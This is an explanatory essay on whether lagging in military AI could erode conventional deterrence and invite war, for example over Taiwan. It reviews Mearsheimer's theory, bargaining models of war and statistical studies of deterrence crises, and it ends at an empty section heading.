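# Does AI-driven military competition raise the risk of war by weakening conventional deterrence?

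## What is conventional deterrence, and what does AI have to do with it?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that it would end up worse off if it did. Conventional deterrence relies on non-nuclear military force, such as soldiers, ships, aircraft, and missiles with ordinary warheads. It is far older than nuclear deterrence, and most states have no other kind.

Many defence analysts now connect conventional deterrence with artificial intelligence. They argue that a great power that is slow to adopt AI could lose its edge in conventional forces, which would tempt rivals to risk war. They usually have in mind Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and that the United States has armed for decades without promising outright to defend.

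### The basic terms

Deterrence by denial makes an attack look unlikely to achieve its aim, which is the main purpose of mines off an invasion beach. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, such as bombing the invader's ports. Extended deterrence uses either method to protect a third party, such as an ally. Haffa (2018), in *The Future of Conventional Deterrence*, calls it inherently less credible than deterring an attack on oneself. An opponent may well doubt that one country will fight for another.

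Immediate deterrence responds to a specific threatened attack. General deterrence discourages attack in ordinary times, when nobody is actively planning one. A slowly eroding military edge is mainly a problem for general deterrence, because a rival that never seriously considered attacking might begin to.

Haffa, a retired US Air Force colonel, names three requirements for any deterrent: the capability to carry out the threat, a credible will to do so, and clear communication of both. He also explains why conventional deterrence is less dependable than nuclear deterrence. Cold War analysts studying a nuclear exchange had to consider two main actors, a finite number of weapons and losses they could calculate. A conventional war depends far more on circumstances, and a leader may think the consequences of losing one are modest enough to risk. But a state can carry out a conventional threat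 without inviting its own destruction, so an opponent has less reason to think it is bluffing.

The conventional balance is the relative ability of two sides to win a non-nuclear war. The overall balance includes everything each side has, while the local balance includes only what each can use at the place and time of the fight. The two can differ a great deal. Taiwan is just across a strait from the Chinese mainland and an ocean away from California, so American forces could be stronger worldwide but weaker in the opening weeks of a war there.

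US policy already treats the military balance as important for peace. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the Trump administration told the Pentagon to "maintain a favorable balance of military power in the Indo-Pacific", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* (2026) quotes the plan to do this through "a strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

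### Four ways to deter with conventional forces

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, divides conventional deterrence into four types, a finer division than denial and punishment. He illustrates the four types with a possible Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the three small Baltic members of NATO.

The oldest of them is the threat of battlefield defeat. In the Baltics, this would require a force strong enough to stop the invaders before they reached their objectives, which would have to be much larger than the one NATO kept there when Mueller wrote. Punitive resistance requires less of the defender, which concedes that it may lose but threatens to make the attacker suffer more than victory is worth, as Switzerland long did. A Baltic force designed for this would only need to inflict losses heavy enough to make the invasion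 unattractive.

The other two types involve threats that extend beyond the scene of the attack. Under strategic retaliation, NATO would strike valuable targets inside Russia or exposed Russian forces in another theatre. Under strategic defeat, it would commit little to a defence of the Baltics that might be doomed, and would instead threaten to mobilise its greater resources, free the lost territory and win the long war.

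In practice the types overlap, since an army that fights to win also inflicts losses on the attacker. But they do not depend on the same balance of forces. A threat of battlefield defeat requires a favorable local balance, while a threat of strategic defeat requires a favorable overall balance and the endurance to use it. Punitive resistance can work even for a state that is plainly weaker both locally and overall. A power that loses its local advantage may therefore still be able to deter, though an attacker may find its remaining threats easier to dismiss. Mueller points out that attackers find it hard to discount immediate battlefield losses but can easily imagine escaping a counteroffensive months later.

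### What the attacker believes, and what it expects from peace

Deterrence depends on what a potential attacker believes, so tank numbers and software affect its decision only to the extent that they shape those beliefs. A government may attack because it wrongly thinks it can win, or hold back because it wrongly thinks it will lose.

That government is also making a comparison. War has to look worse than the alternative, and the alternative is whatever the government expects to happen if it does not fight. A rough sketch in symbols helps. Let *p* be the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, *V* the value it puts on success, *C* the cost it expects from fighting, and *S* the value it puts on staying at peace. It attacks if

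*pV* − *C* > *S*

Suppose a government values success in war at 100 and failure at nothing, and fighting subtracts 30 whatever the outcome. With a 40 per cent chance of success, war is worth 40 − 30 = 10. If peace is worth 20, the government does not attack. If it comes to expect strangulation or collapse, and so thinks peace is worth nothing, it attacks, even though its chance of success is still only 40 per cent. Japan in 1941 is the standard example of a state that chose a very dangerous war as the least bad of its options.

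Governments do not actually make this calculation, and Haffa records the objection that leaders who start wars may attend more to domestic needs than to the enemy's forces. Still, the sketch shows where the military balance matters. Denial lowers *p*, punishment raises *C*, and reassurance, such as a believable promise not to push Taiwan towards formal independence, raises *S*. The military balance affects only *p* and *C*, so a shift in it can be harmless if the potential attacker is content with peace, but decisive if the attacker is already close to choosing war.

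In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Mueller applies both points to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks better than people can. He argues that deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress towards such systems than on decision-makers' beliefs and expectations about it.

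### What "military AI" covers

Armed forces used AI long before chatbots. In the late 1980s the US military had a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the Belfer Center at Harvard describes as software for optimising the transport of people and supplies. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate the analysis of drone video.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, groups current and near-term military uses of AI into four categories. AI can sift large volumes of intelligence. It can support decisions by modelling scenarios or recommending a course of action. It can be built into weapons, especially drones. It can also find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, or help to fix them. Logistics is a fifth use, and the oldest.

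The Pentagon's programme is at least as wide. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, a Department of War press release of January 2026, announces seven lead projects, none of which is itself a weapon. One, Swarm Forge, will test new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces. Others cover AI agents for battle management, combat simulation, the rapid conversion of technical intelligence into weapons, office workflows, and access to commercial chat models for the whole department. Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", though it is not yet clear what that will mean in practice.

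This breadth is why scholars call AI a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, which are built into many other technologies, rather than to a single weapon such as a missile or a submarine. He concludes that adoption matters more than invention. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a base for spotter planes supporting its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval war. Horowitz fears that, with AI, the United States will repeat the British experience.

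People inside the US defence establishment say much the same. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often singled out adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military impact depends mostly on assimilation and much less on the technology. OpenAI has an interest in faster adoption, but Danzig's point does not depend on that interest.

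Scholars agree less about whom a general-purpose technology favours. Horowitz thinks that if military algorithms stay close to commercial ones, they will spread quickly and narrow the gap between countries such as the United States and China. If the important military uses turn out to be specialised, or the computing is too expensive for most countries, early adopters will keep their lead longer.

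Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, doubt that such technologies narrow the gap between stronger and weaker militaries at all. They argue that a general-purpose technology has broad military effects that arrive slowly and are partly indirect, because the technology also makes a country's industry more productive. The armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Their evidence comes from the history of electricity. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to build on them, and it fell behind Britain in military electrification while keeping pace with it in submarines. The comparison with submarines is a clever control because it holds the countries and the period fixed. But this is only one historical case, and it doesn't clearly show what would happen between two countries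 that both have large AI industries.

Another consequence is that nobody can count military AI. Naval staffs before 1914 could count each other's battleships, and Cold War analysts could estimate missile numbers, but CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) notes that AI "is software—not hardware". In their chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military versions are virtually indistinguishable, which makes it easy for states to hide the military ones. Lonergan notes that the models are opaque even to the engineers who build them, and that the incentive to keep a capability secret makes it awkward to display as a threat. These problems complicate conventional deterrence, which depends on the opponent's estimate of one's strength.

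Lonergan concludes that AI will probably have no uniform effect on deterrence. Better intelligence might reduce misjudgement. Faster and more autonomous weapons might make a threat more believable, but they might also make it harder to assure opponents that the threat will not be carried out if they show restraint.

### The argument in four links

The claim that a lag in AI invites war can now be set out in full. It has four links.

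1. The conventional balance decides whether deterrence holds. This is already open to dispute: the political scientist John Mearsheimer, whose work in the 1980s made the term "conventional deterrence" familiar, put the weight on whether the attacker expects a short and fairly cheap war.
2. AI can shift that balance.
3. One side is in fact falling behind. In most versions it is the United States, with China gaining.
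4. Rivals will see the shift and act on it.

Any link can fail while the others hold. AI might shift the balance towards the defender, in which case its spread would strengthen deterrence. China might gain a real advantage but not trust it enough to risk an invasion. Because deterrence depends on beliefs, Chinese leaders could also start a war because they believed in an American decline that had not happened. The third link therefore matters less than its prominence in public debate suggests, although a real decline would make that belief more likely and a war more likely to go badly for the United States.

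In his chapter, Mueller similarly writes that two things have to happen before competition over AI leads to more wars. AI must give leaders a motive to use force, whether insecurity, hubris or a sense of invincibility. Then deterrence must fail, meaning those leaders consider the likely consequences and decide to attack anyway. He observes that discussion of AI and stability often focuses on the motive.

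The war in question would be a deliberate gamble, in which leaders choose to fight because their odds look better than they used to. RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, lists this gamble first, under shifts in the balance of power, followed by five other ways AI could contribute to war. One of these, a lower cost of aggression, would affect the same decision. Preventive war, in which a state attacks now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later, is different from the gamble, and so is accidental escalation, in which an AI system's unintended action leads to a crisis. The list also includes leaders who respond to upheaval at home with aggression abroad, and bad advice from decision-support software.

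The distinction between these routes to war matters because their remedies conflict. In the gamble, a side attacks because its odds have improved, whereas in a preventive war it attacks because it expects them to get worse. China may see an opportunity to attack if the United States lags in military AI, or fear losing its opportunity if the United States pulls far ahead. Faster American adoption would reduce the first danger but might well increase the second. It would do nothing in itself to prevent accidents, though Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident.

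Burdette and his co-authors judge that none of the six routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and that nuclear weapons still discourage aggression even if the balance of conventional forces shifts.

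## Why would a lost conventional edge tempt a rival to start a war?

Leaders who see an opponent weaken still have to decide that a war would go well enough to be worth starting. The best-known theory of how they decide comes from John Mearsheimer's *Conventional Deterrence* (1985). Mearsheimer argued that deterrence depends most on the attacker's strategy, meaning its plan for using its forces and the kind of war it expects the plan to produce. He rejected the claims that deterrence is largely a matter of how many troops and tanks each side has and that it fails when "offensive" weapons dominate.

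In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about his book, Mearsheimer (2018) explained that he studied cases in which two large armies face each other and at least one side is thinking of attacking. He left nuclear weapons aside. In such cases, leaders consider how the fighting will go, what losses it will bring, and how badly they need to change the political situation. Military considerations usually decide the matter, but a strong enough political motive can override them.

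### Three ways to attack

Mearsheimer (2026), in *Origins of the War In Ukraine*, a video lecture, set out the three strategies open to an attacker in a large conventional war. One is the blitzkrieg, which aims at a quick and decisive victory. According to a review of his book in the magazine Chronicles, he uses the word for a strategy that paralyses and disrupts the enemy's forces instead of destroying them. Typically, an armoured force breaks through at one point and drives deep into the rear, so that the defending army collapses before it has fought most of its battles. The American Conservative quotes his later remark that a blitzkrieg requires a flexible command structure, with soldiers at every level who can act on their own initiative.

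An attrition strategy also aims at decisive victory, but more slowly, by wearing down the other side's forces in battle after battle. Under a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes a piece of territory and then defends it, without trying to defeat its opponent.

Mearsheimer expects deterrence to fail when leaders believe they can carry out a blitzkrieg, and to hold when they believe they can win only by attrition, because nobody wants that kind of war. A limited-aims attack is the easiest of the three to carry out, but it leaves the victim with an army able to keep fighting and with a reason to do so. The attacker then tends to end up in a war of attrition, so he expects deterrence to usually hold in this case too.

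On this account, losing a military edge raises the risk of war to the extent that it gives the rival a believable plan for a quick win. The United States could lose much of its lead over China without much danger if Chinese planners still expected a long war. But if they thought they had found a way around that lead, the danger could be serious even while the United States kept it on paper.

### The cases

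The fall of France fits the theory best. Hitler wanted to attack soon after Poland fell in September 1939, but his generals held him back because they were not confident of winning. Germany attacked in May 1940, when it had a plan that promised a quick and decisive victory. Superior numbers had little to do with it, and the Chronicles review cites the campaign as proof of Mearsheimer's point that the ratio of forces is a poor guide to who will win.

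A year later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, again expecting a quick victory, but did not get one. Mearsheimer argues that the Germans would not have attacked if they had foreseen a war of attrition. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, gives a reason not to generalize too much from 1940. The German success owed much to fortunate surprise and to poor French and British performance, and the distances and climate of the Soviet Union ruled out an equally sudden collapse there.

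In Poland in 1939, by contrast, German forces were far superior in numbers and quality, and the Soviet Union had promised to attack from the east. Mearsheimer treats this as an overwhelming advantage, which makes a state that wants to change the status quo especially hard to deter. An attacker that strong doesn't need a clever plan, so the balance of forces matters more directly in Poland than in the other cases. But Poland is also the case least like the United States and China, since neither has anything close to that margin over the other.

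In 1973 and 1941, the leaders of Egypt and Japan respectively attacked much stronger opponents that they knew they could not defeat. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, took a strip of the Israeli-held Sinai and dug in. President Sadat thought that only force would convince the Israelis that Egypt had to have the Sinai back. Japan attacked the United States, which was strangling the Japanese economy. Mearsheimer counts both attacks as limited-aims strategies that leaders adopted because the political pressure to act was so intense.

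The Japanese case fits Mearsheimer's theory less well than he allows. Michaels (2022), in *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions*, quotes a Japanese policy paper of September 1941 predicting a long war that would become "a war of endurance". Its drafters thought an American surrender almost impossible, but hoped that early victories in the south, or a British surrender, might turn American opinion against the war. So Japan's government expected attrition and attacked anyway. Mearsheimer can explain this by the political motive, but that would mean the prospect of a long war deters only governments that find continued peace tolerable.

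Most Western observers see Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a failed blitzkrieg. Mearsheimer calls it a limited-aims attack, mainly because the force was small. He puts it at 190,000 troops at most, whereas Germany sent 1.5 million into the western half of Poland in 1939. He adds that the Russian government proposed talks the day after the invasion. But a government that expected the Ukrainian state to collapse within days might also have sent a small army, and driving on the capital is an unusual way to seize limited territory. On either reading, the attack turned into a war of attrition. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive did not end it, and in *Bound to Lose* Mearsheimer described that offensive as a blitzkrieg with no real chance of success.

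### The gamble in numbers

The hope of a quick win can strongly affect whether an attacker starts a war, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose the attacker values victory at 100 and, on the same scale, its losses at 20 in a short war and 80 in a long one. It has only a 40 per cent chance of winning the long war.

A quick victory is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. A long war is worth 40 − 80 = −40, so an attacker who expected one for certain would stay at home. If *q* is the attacker's estimate of its chance of a quick win, and a long war follows whenever the quick win fails, the expected value of attacking is

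80*q* − 40(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 40

This comes to zero when *q* is one-third.

| Chance of a quick win | Chance of winning in the end | Expected cost of the war | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | 65 | −10 |
| 33⅓% | 60% | 60 | 0 |
| 40% | 64% | 56 | +8 |

When the attacker puts its chance of a quick win at 25 per cent, it already thinks it will probably win in the end, but it still does better by staying at peace. Raising that estimate to 40 per cent adds only nine percentage points to its overall chance of victory. But it also lowers the average losses the attacker expects from fighting, and the two changes together make attack worthwhile. Losing a conventional edge is therefore dangerous if the edge was what made a quick win look unlikely.

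These results assume that the attacker values peace at zero. If it values peace at −15, attacking is better than waiting even at 25 per cent, where an attack is worth −10. Japan was in roughly this position in 1941.

The defender can also deter an attack by making a long war more costly for the attacker. If that cost rises from 80 to 100, the attacker needs a 43 per cent chance of a quick win to break even, and the government that put its chance at 40 per cent again faces an expected loss of 4. A power that has lost some of its advantage in the opening weeks might therefore restore deterrence with deeper ammunition stocks and a larger industrial base. This works only if the attacker believes that it will face a long war unless it wins quickly.

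### The fait accompli

An attacker may hope to gain something without having to fight a larger war. In a fait accompli, the modern form of the limited-aims gamble, a state seizes something quickly and leaves the other side to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014, almost without fighting, and kept it. Argentina tried the same with the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain sent a fleet and took them back.

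The attacker here is relying mainly on the victim's restraint, and when the prize is small it must be very confident of that restraint. Suppose the territory is worth 30, and seizing it brings losses of 5 if the victim gives way. If the victim fights, the attacker faces the same long war as before, with losses of 80 and a 40 per cent chance of winning. To prefer attacking to a peace worth 0, it must be about 73 per cent sure that the victim will accept the loss. This fits Mearsheimer's view that limited aims are usually unattractive. If peace is worth −15, 57 per cent is enough.

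White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, argues that Mearsheimer overlooked opportunistic "grabs" of this kind during the Cold War. That is a little unfair, since limited aims are one of Mearsheimer's three strategies, but he did give them less weight than the governments concerned did. Francis Pym, the British defence secretary, told the prime minister in 1980 that an attack at short notice and the prospect of a short war were far more attractive to the Soviet Union.

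An invasion of Taiwan would combine two of these strategies. China would seek a quick and decisive victory over Taiwan and a fait accompli against the United States, hoping that Washington would not fight a long war to free an island that had already fallen. Chinese leaders would therefore need to believe both that Taiwan would fall before enough help arrived and that the United States would then give up. The loss of America's conventional edge would most directly encourage the belief in a rapid conquest. It could also encourage them to hope that the United States would give up, because a counteroffensive would look likely to bring unacceptable losses.

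The theory needs some adjustment to fit this case, because Mearsheimer wrote about armies on land, and he concedes that deterrence between China and the United States depends largely on air and naval forces. Speed is much harder to achieve across water. Blagden points out that the German army routed the British in France in 1940 but could not follow them across the Channel, because Germany did not control the sea and air. Even so, Mearsheimer thinks China would probably be difficult to deter in a crisis over Taiwan, because it is so committed to ending the island's independence.

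### Disputes over method and over NATO

Critics of Mearsheimer's method have focused on his definitions. The Chronicles reviewer objects that he defines blitzkrieg too narrowly and attrition too broadly, counting even the encirclement and destruction of an army as attrition. His definition of blitzkrieg therefore excludes the 1939 campaign in Poland, which gave rise to the word. The objection is fair, but the German government did expect to beat Poland quickly and with few losses, so Mearsheimer's broader claim holds even if the campaign is classified differently.

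A more serious problem is that the categories can fit almost any outcome. If a state attacks without hope of a quick win, one can always attribute the attack to intense political pressure. It is also unclear how long deterrence must last to count as a success. Mearsheimer cites the German generals' reluctance in 1939 as a case of deterrence holding, yet the attack came the following May. Explaining why an attack was delayed is useful to a defender who needs time, but it doesn't explain why states stay at peace.

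Blagden disputes the role that Mearsheimer gives to technology. Mearsheimer denies that blitzkrieg has anything to do with the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the technology and geography of the day make attacking or defending easier. He argues that Hitler already wanted war and went looking for the means. Blagden accepts that the motive was political but replies that the means still had to exist. Tanks could not operate well in deserts until their engines had good enough sand filters, and portable anti-tank weapons later made open farmland more dangerous for them. Blagden's argument seems stronger. The point matters for AI because Mearsheimer said in 2018 that he did not expect AI to make conventional deterrence any more or less likely to work.

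Michaels disputes a broader assumption, common in policy debates, that war results mainly from a perceived military imbalance. In October 1962 the United States had the forces to overthrow the Cuban government, but its leaders worried about casualties, world opinion, the difficulty of installing a new government and a possible Soviet move against West Berlin, and they did not invade. Mearsheimer's political variable allows for such cases, but the popular argument about a lost edge often doesn't.

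The sharpest dispute concerns Mearsheimer's estimate of NATO in the 1980s. He judged that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could not win quickly despite its larger forces. He expected terrain and towns in West Germany to channel an invasion into three fairly narrow routes, and he thought Soviet officers had too little freedom to exploit sudden openings. He still believes this is why deterrence in Europe was so strong, though he grants that nuclear weapons mattered too.

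White tested the estimate against British government records. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would notice a full mobilisation almost immediately and respond with little delay. But in 1977 British intelligence expected about two weeks' warning, and perhaps as little as two days, while the Chiefs of Staff thought that mobilising the reserves would take 15 to 20 days. Mearsheimer's diagram also showed four British divisions in the front line, where White finds only two. A third was waiting to counter-attack, and the fourth was guarding the rear, some 100 kilometres back. Supplies were in a worse state, and in 1981 the Chiefs of Staff advised that the British army in Germany could not sustain a conventional war for more than four days.

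White concludes that the Warsaw Pact would have won a long conventional war by staying in the fight. If so, the prospect of attrition should have encouraged the side Mearsheimer thought it deterred. White's detailed evidence is British, which makes it a weaker guide to the American and West German forces that held much of the front. It also weakens the estimate more than the theory, because the Soviet Union did not attack. White notes that forces can look credible enough to deter without being able to fight a real war. But if NATO was that weak, the long peace in Europe is poor evidence that a sound conventional balance preserves peace. Soviet leaders may not have known how weak NATO was, may have feared nuclear war, or may not have wanted to invade.

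### Why not settle instead?

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the appeal of an attack is not enough to explain why a war happens. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome they expect from it. An adequate explanation has to show why they could not reach such an agreement. Fearon includes "deterrence failure because of inadequate forces" among the familiar explanations that do not meet this standard.

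The earlier example shows why the objection is strong. An attacker with a 40 per cent chance of a quick win expects to gain 8 from war, so it would do better to accept a concession worth 9. If the defender also values the prize at 100, it expects to lose 64 of that on average in a war and to pay for the war as well, so it should be glad to give up 9. The attacker's new confidence therefore gives the defender a reason to offer a concession that the attacker has good reason to accept.

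The general version uses a bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so A will accept any share above 0.5. Fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B will accept any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war.

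If new weapons raise A's chance of winning to 80 per cent, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9. It is just as wide as before, because its width is what the two sides together would lose by fighting. A should demand more and B should concede more. In this model, the weaker side loses territory or influence, but there is no war. Applied to Taiwan, that would mean a worse deal for Taipei and Washington, perhaps with limits on arms sales or closer political ties to Beijing. Many people who worry about the American edge would consider that a serious loss in itself, but they usually warn about war.

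### When benefits lag behind power

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory, where either can attack instead of answering a proposal. The risk of war in the model depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the division the states would expect from fighting, so a shift in power is dangerous when it widens that gap. Scholars had long disagreed about whether peace is safer when two states are equally strong or when one is much stronger, but in Powell's model neither is safest in general. A weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand, but its stronger rival also demands more.

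In the same example, suppose A holds 0.6 of the territory when its chance of winning is 60 per cent, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the territory's value. If the chance rises to 65 per cent, war is worth 0.55 to A, less than it already has, so it has no reason to threaten anyone. At 80 per cent, war is worth 0.7, and A can credibly threaten to fight unless it gets more. Small shifts are harmless because the losses from fighting exceed the gain. After a large shift, the danger lasts until the division of benefits catches up with the new balance of power.

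On this view, Taiwan would be a worry because the present arrangement took shape when China was much weaker. A further shift in China's favour, through AI or anything else, would widen the existing gap between China's power and what the arrangement gives it. The same shift would matter far less in a region where China was content with what it had. Powell's model is simplified, however. It has only two states, a fixed balance of power and no advantage for the attacker, and every war in it ends in total victory for one side. It therefore leaves out the difference between a short war and a long one, which is central to Mearsheimer's theory.

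In the model, even a wide gap does not lead to war if each side knows how willing the other is to fight, because the weaker side concedes enough to avoid it. A lost edge therefore leads to war only if something prevents that settlement. Fearon is sceptical that the obstacle is an indivisible prize, as Taiwan's sovereignty might seem to be, because governments can usually trade concessions on other issues. Leaders may also reject a settlement because they gain from a war while others bear the burden. Fearon thinks this matters a good deal in practice, although he leaves it out of his theory.

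Among rational governments, he considers two explanations for war convincing. One is that they misjudge the odds or each other's resolve, and cannot correct the mistake by talking because each has reason to bluff. If A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent while B puts A's chance at 55 per cent, A will insist on at least 0.7 and B will offer at most 0.65. The other is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side, once stronger, cannot be trusted to keep it. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to this problem, and in each the cause is a large, rapid shift in power. Losing an edge in military AI would therefore be most dangerous if the two governments disagreed about how much it mattered, or if power shifted so quickly that no promise could be trusted.

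## Does the historical record show that the balance of forces decides?

Mearsheimer built his theory on a few famous wars. Other political scientists have tested the link between military strength and deterrence on dozens of crises at a time, including many that ended without fighting. They have found fairly good evidence that forces near the scene of a dispute matter, but much weaker evidence that a general military edge prevents war. Motives and promises often seem to matter as much as forces do.

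### Local strength and overall strength

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) assembled 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another (the protégé) and a third (the defender) openly warned the first not to attack. These are cases of extended and immediate deterrence. The United States would be in roughly the defender's position if China massed forces opposite Taiwan. Huth and Russett left out attacks that came without such a warning, such as North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and Argentina's seizure of the Falklands.

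Huth and Russett counted deterrence as a failure if the attacker used substantial force or got its way by threatening to use it. *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), their later defence of this work, lists Munich in 1938 as a failure even though no war followed at once. It lists Israel's threats against Syria in 1970 as a success because Syria's intervention in Jordan stayed below their threshold of 200 to 250 deaths.

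Their model adds one element to the earlier sketch of an attacker's choice, which is doubt about whether the defender will fight. Let *r* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that it will, *W* the value of the resulting war, *G* the value of a gain that nobody contests, and *S* the value of staying at peace. The attacker goes ahead if

*rW* + (1 − *r*)*G* > *S*

A strong defender lowers *W*. Close ties between the defender and the protégé raise *r*, because they give the defender more reason to fight.

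Huth and Russett found that deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defender and when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting. They found no systematic effect from a formal alliance, the overall strategic balance, nuclear weapons, or the defender's firmness in earlier crises. Of their four measures of military capability, local forces had by far the strongest effect.

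In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, Huth (1988) revised the list to 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. He analysed them with probit, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and measured the balance in three ways. The immediate balance compares the ground troops each side has at the scene or can send there at once. The short-term balance adds the rest of the standing ground and air forces and the first class of trained reserves. The long-term balance includes population and industry to reflect the ability to sustain a long war.

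Following Mearsheimer, Huth expected the immediate and short-term balances to matter most, because they determine whether the attacker can win quickly. As he expected, deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny a quick and decisive victory, while the long-term balance had no reliable effect. Success was also more likely when the defender practised reciprocity, matching the attacker's military moves without exceeding them and negotiating firmly but flexibly. His model classified 84 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 59 per cent for predicting success every time, since deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 crises.

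Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, describe two crises that illustrate the importance of local forces. In June 1937 Soviet troops seized some islands on the border with Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in north-east China. Japan sent enough troops to match them, and the Soviet troops left. A year later Soviet forces occupied a disputed hill on the same frontier. By then Japan was bogged down in its war with China and committed only 10,000 men against 20,000 Soviet troops. The Soviet troops stayed, and a short border battle followed. The Soviet Union had the larger armed forces overall in both years, but the local balance had shifted in its favour.

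### Which crises count?

In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) argued that most of these cases were not tests of deterrence. They researched the cases again, had their students code them independently, and compared the results. According to Fearon (2002), they accepted only 10 of the cases.

Lebow and Stein objected that several cases involved compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something or to stop doing it. In 1913, for example, Austria-Hungary forced Serbia to end its occupation of northern Albania. They also objected that some supposed attackers may never have intended to attack. Huth and Russett credited the United States with deterring a Soviet attack on Turkey in 1946, but Lebow and Stein cited historians who see the Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic. Specialists can disagree even about a well-documented crisis. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948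 as a success for American deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke had counted it as a failure in an influential earlier study.

These disputes directly affect estimates of how much the balance of forces matters. If a state never meant to attack, its restraint is not evidence that the defender's army deterred it, but the case still counts in the statistics as a success for that army.

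Huth and Russett rejected almost all of the criticism. They argued that researchers should identify a threat by what a state does, since records of its intentions often don't exist. For Turkey, they relied on British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements in March 1946. They attributed the disagreement over Berlin to George and Smoke's focus on deterring other kinds of action. They also objected that including only seriously motivated attackers would bias the sample, which seems right, since those attackers are the least likely to back down.

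But Huth and Russett had dropped some of their 1984 cases after learning that the supposed attacker never intended to attack, so they too considered intentions relevant. One side's list of ten cases is too short for much statistical work, and the other's list of 58 probably includes some cases wrongly counted as successes. The finding about local forces is therefore less secure than its statistical significance suggests.

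### The crises that never happened

Even a perfect list of crises would leave out states that were thoroughly deterred, because those states made no threats. A crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed, so researchers who study crises see an unusual set of challengers.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. In it, 100 countries have a powerful ally and 100 do not, and each country has a hostile neighbour. In each group, 10 neighbours are determined and 90 are opportunists. Among the countries without an ally, all 10 determined neighbours and 30 opportunists make threats. A defender then warns them, the opportunists back down, and the determined neighbours attack. Among the countries with an ally, the opportunists make no threats. Six determined neighbours do, and four of them attack despite the warning.

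| | Crises | Attacks | Share of crises in which deterrence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 countries with an ally | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 100 countries without an ally | 40 | 10 | 75% |

The countries with allies suffered fewer than half as many attacks as those without, but a researcher who saw only the crises would conclude that alliances undermine deterrence.

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) developed this argument with a formal model and reanalysed the 58 crises. As Fearon expected, defenders with an alliance were somewhat more likely to fight for the protégé, but their warnings were somewhat less likely to work. The correlations are small (0.17 and −0.12), and trade ties did not follow the predicted pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

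Military strength has a more complicated effect, because it also influences what rivals choose to challenge. Fearon expected a weak state to avoid threatening a strong one over anything vital and to probe where the strong state might not care enough to fight. A firm warning would then usually make the weak state back down. Deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises in which a minor power challenged a major one, compared with 16 of the other 38. For example, Guatemala twice threatened Belize in the 1970s and twice backed down when Britain responded. Guatemala's leaders surely knew that Britain was stronger, but they could not have known whether it would bother to defend a small territory in Central America.

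If Fearon is right, part of the apparent effect of the military balance in Huth's data comes from weak states testing strong ones over minor issues. Fearon still expects military strength to help with general deterrence, where it prevents challenges that therefore never appear in any list of crises. A power that lost its military advantage might face bolder challenges over more important issues well before any war.

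A later data set, covering 1895 to 1985, separates compromise from outright success and failure. *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* reports that compromise was the only outcome strongly associated with the balance of power. This finding fits the bargaining theory of war, in which a change in relative strength usually changes the terms of a settlement.

### Why more strength can first mean more war

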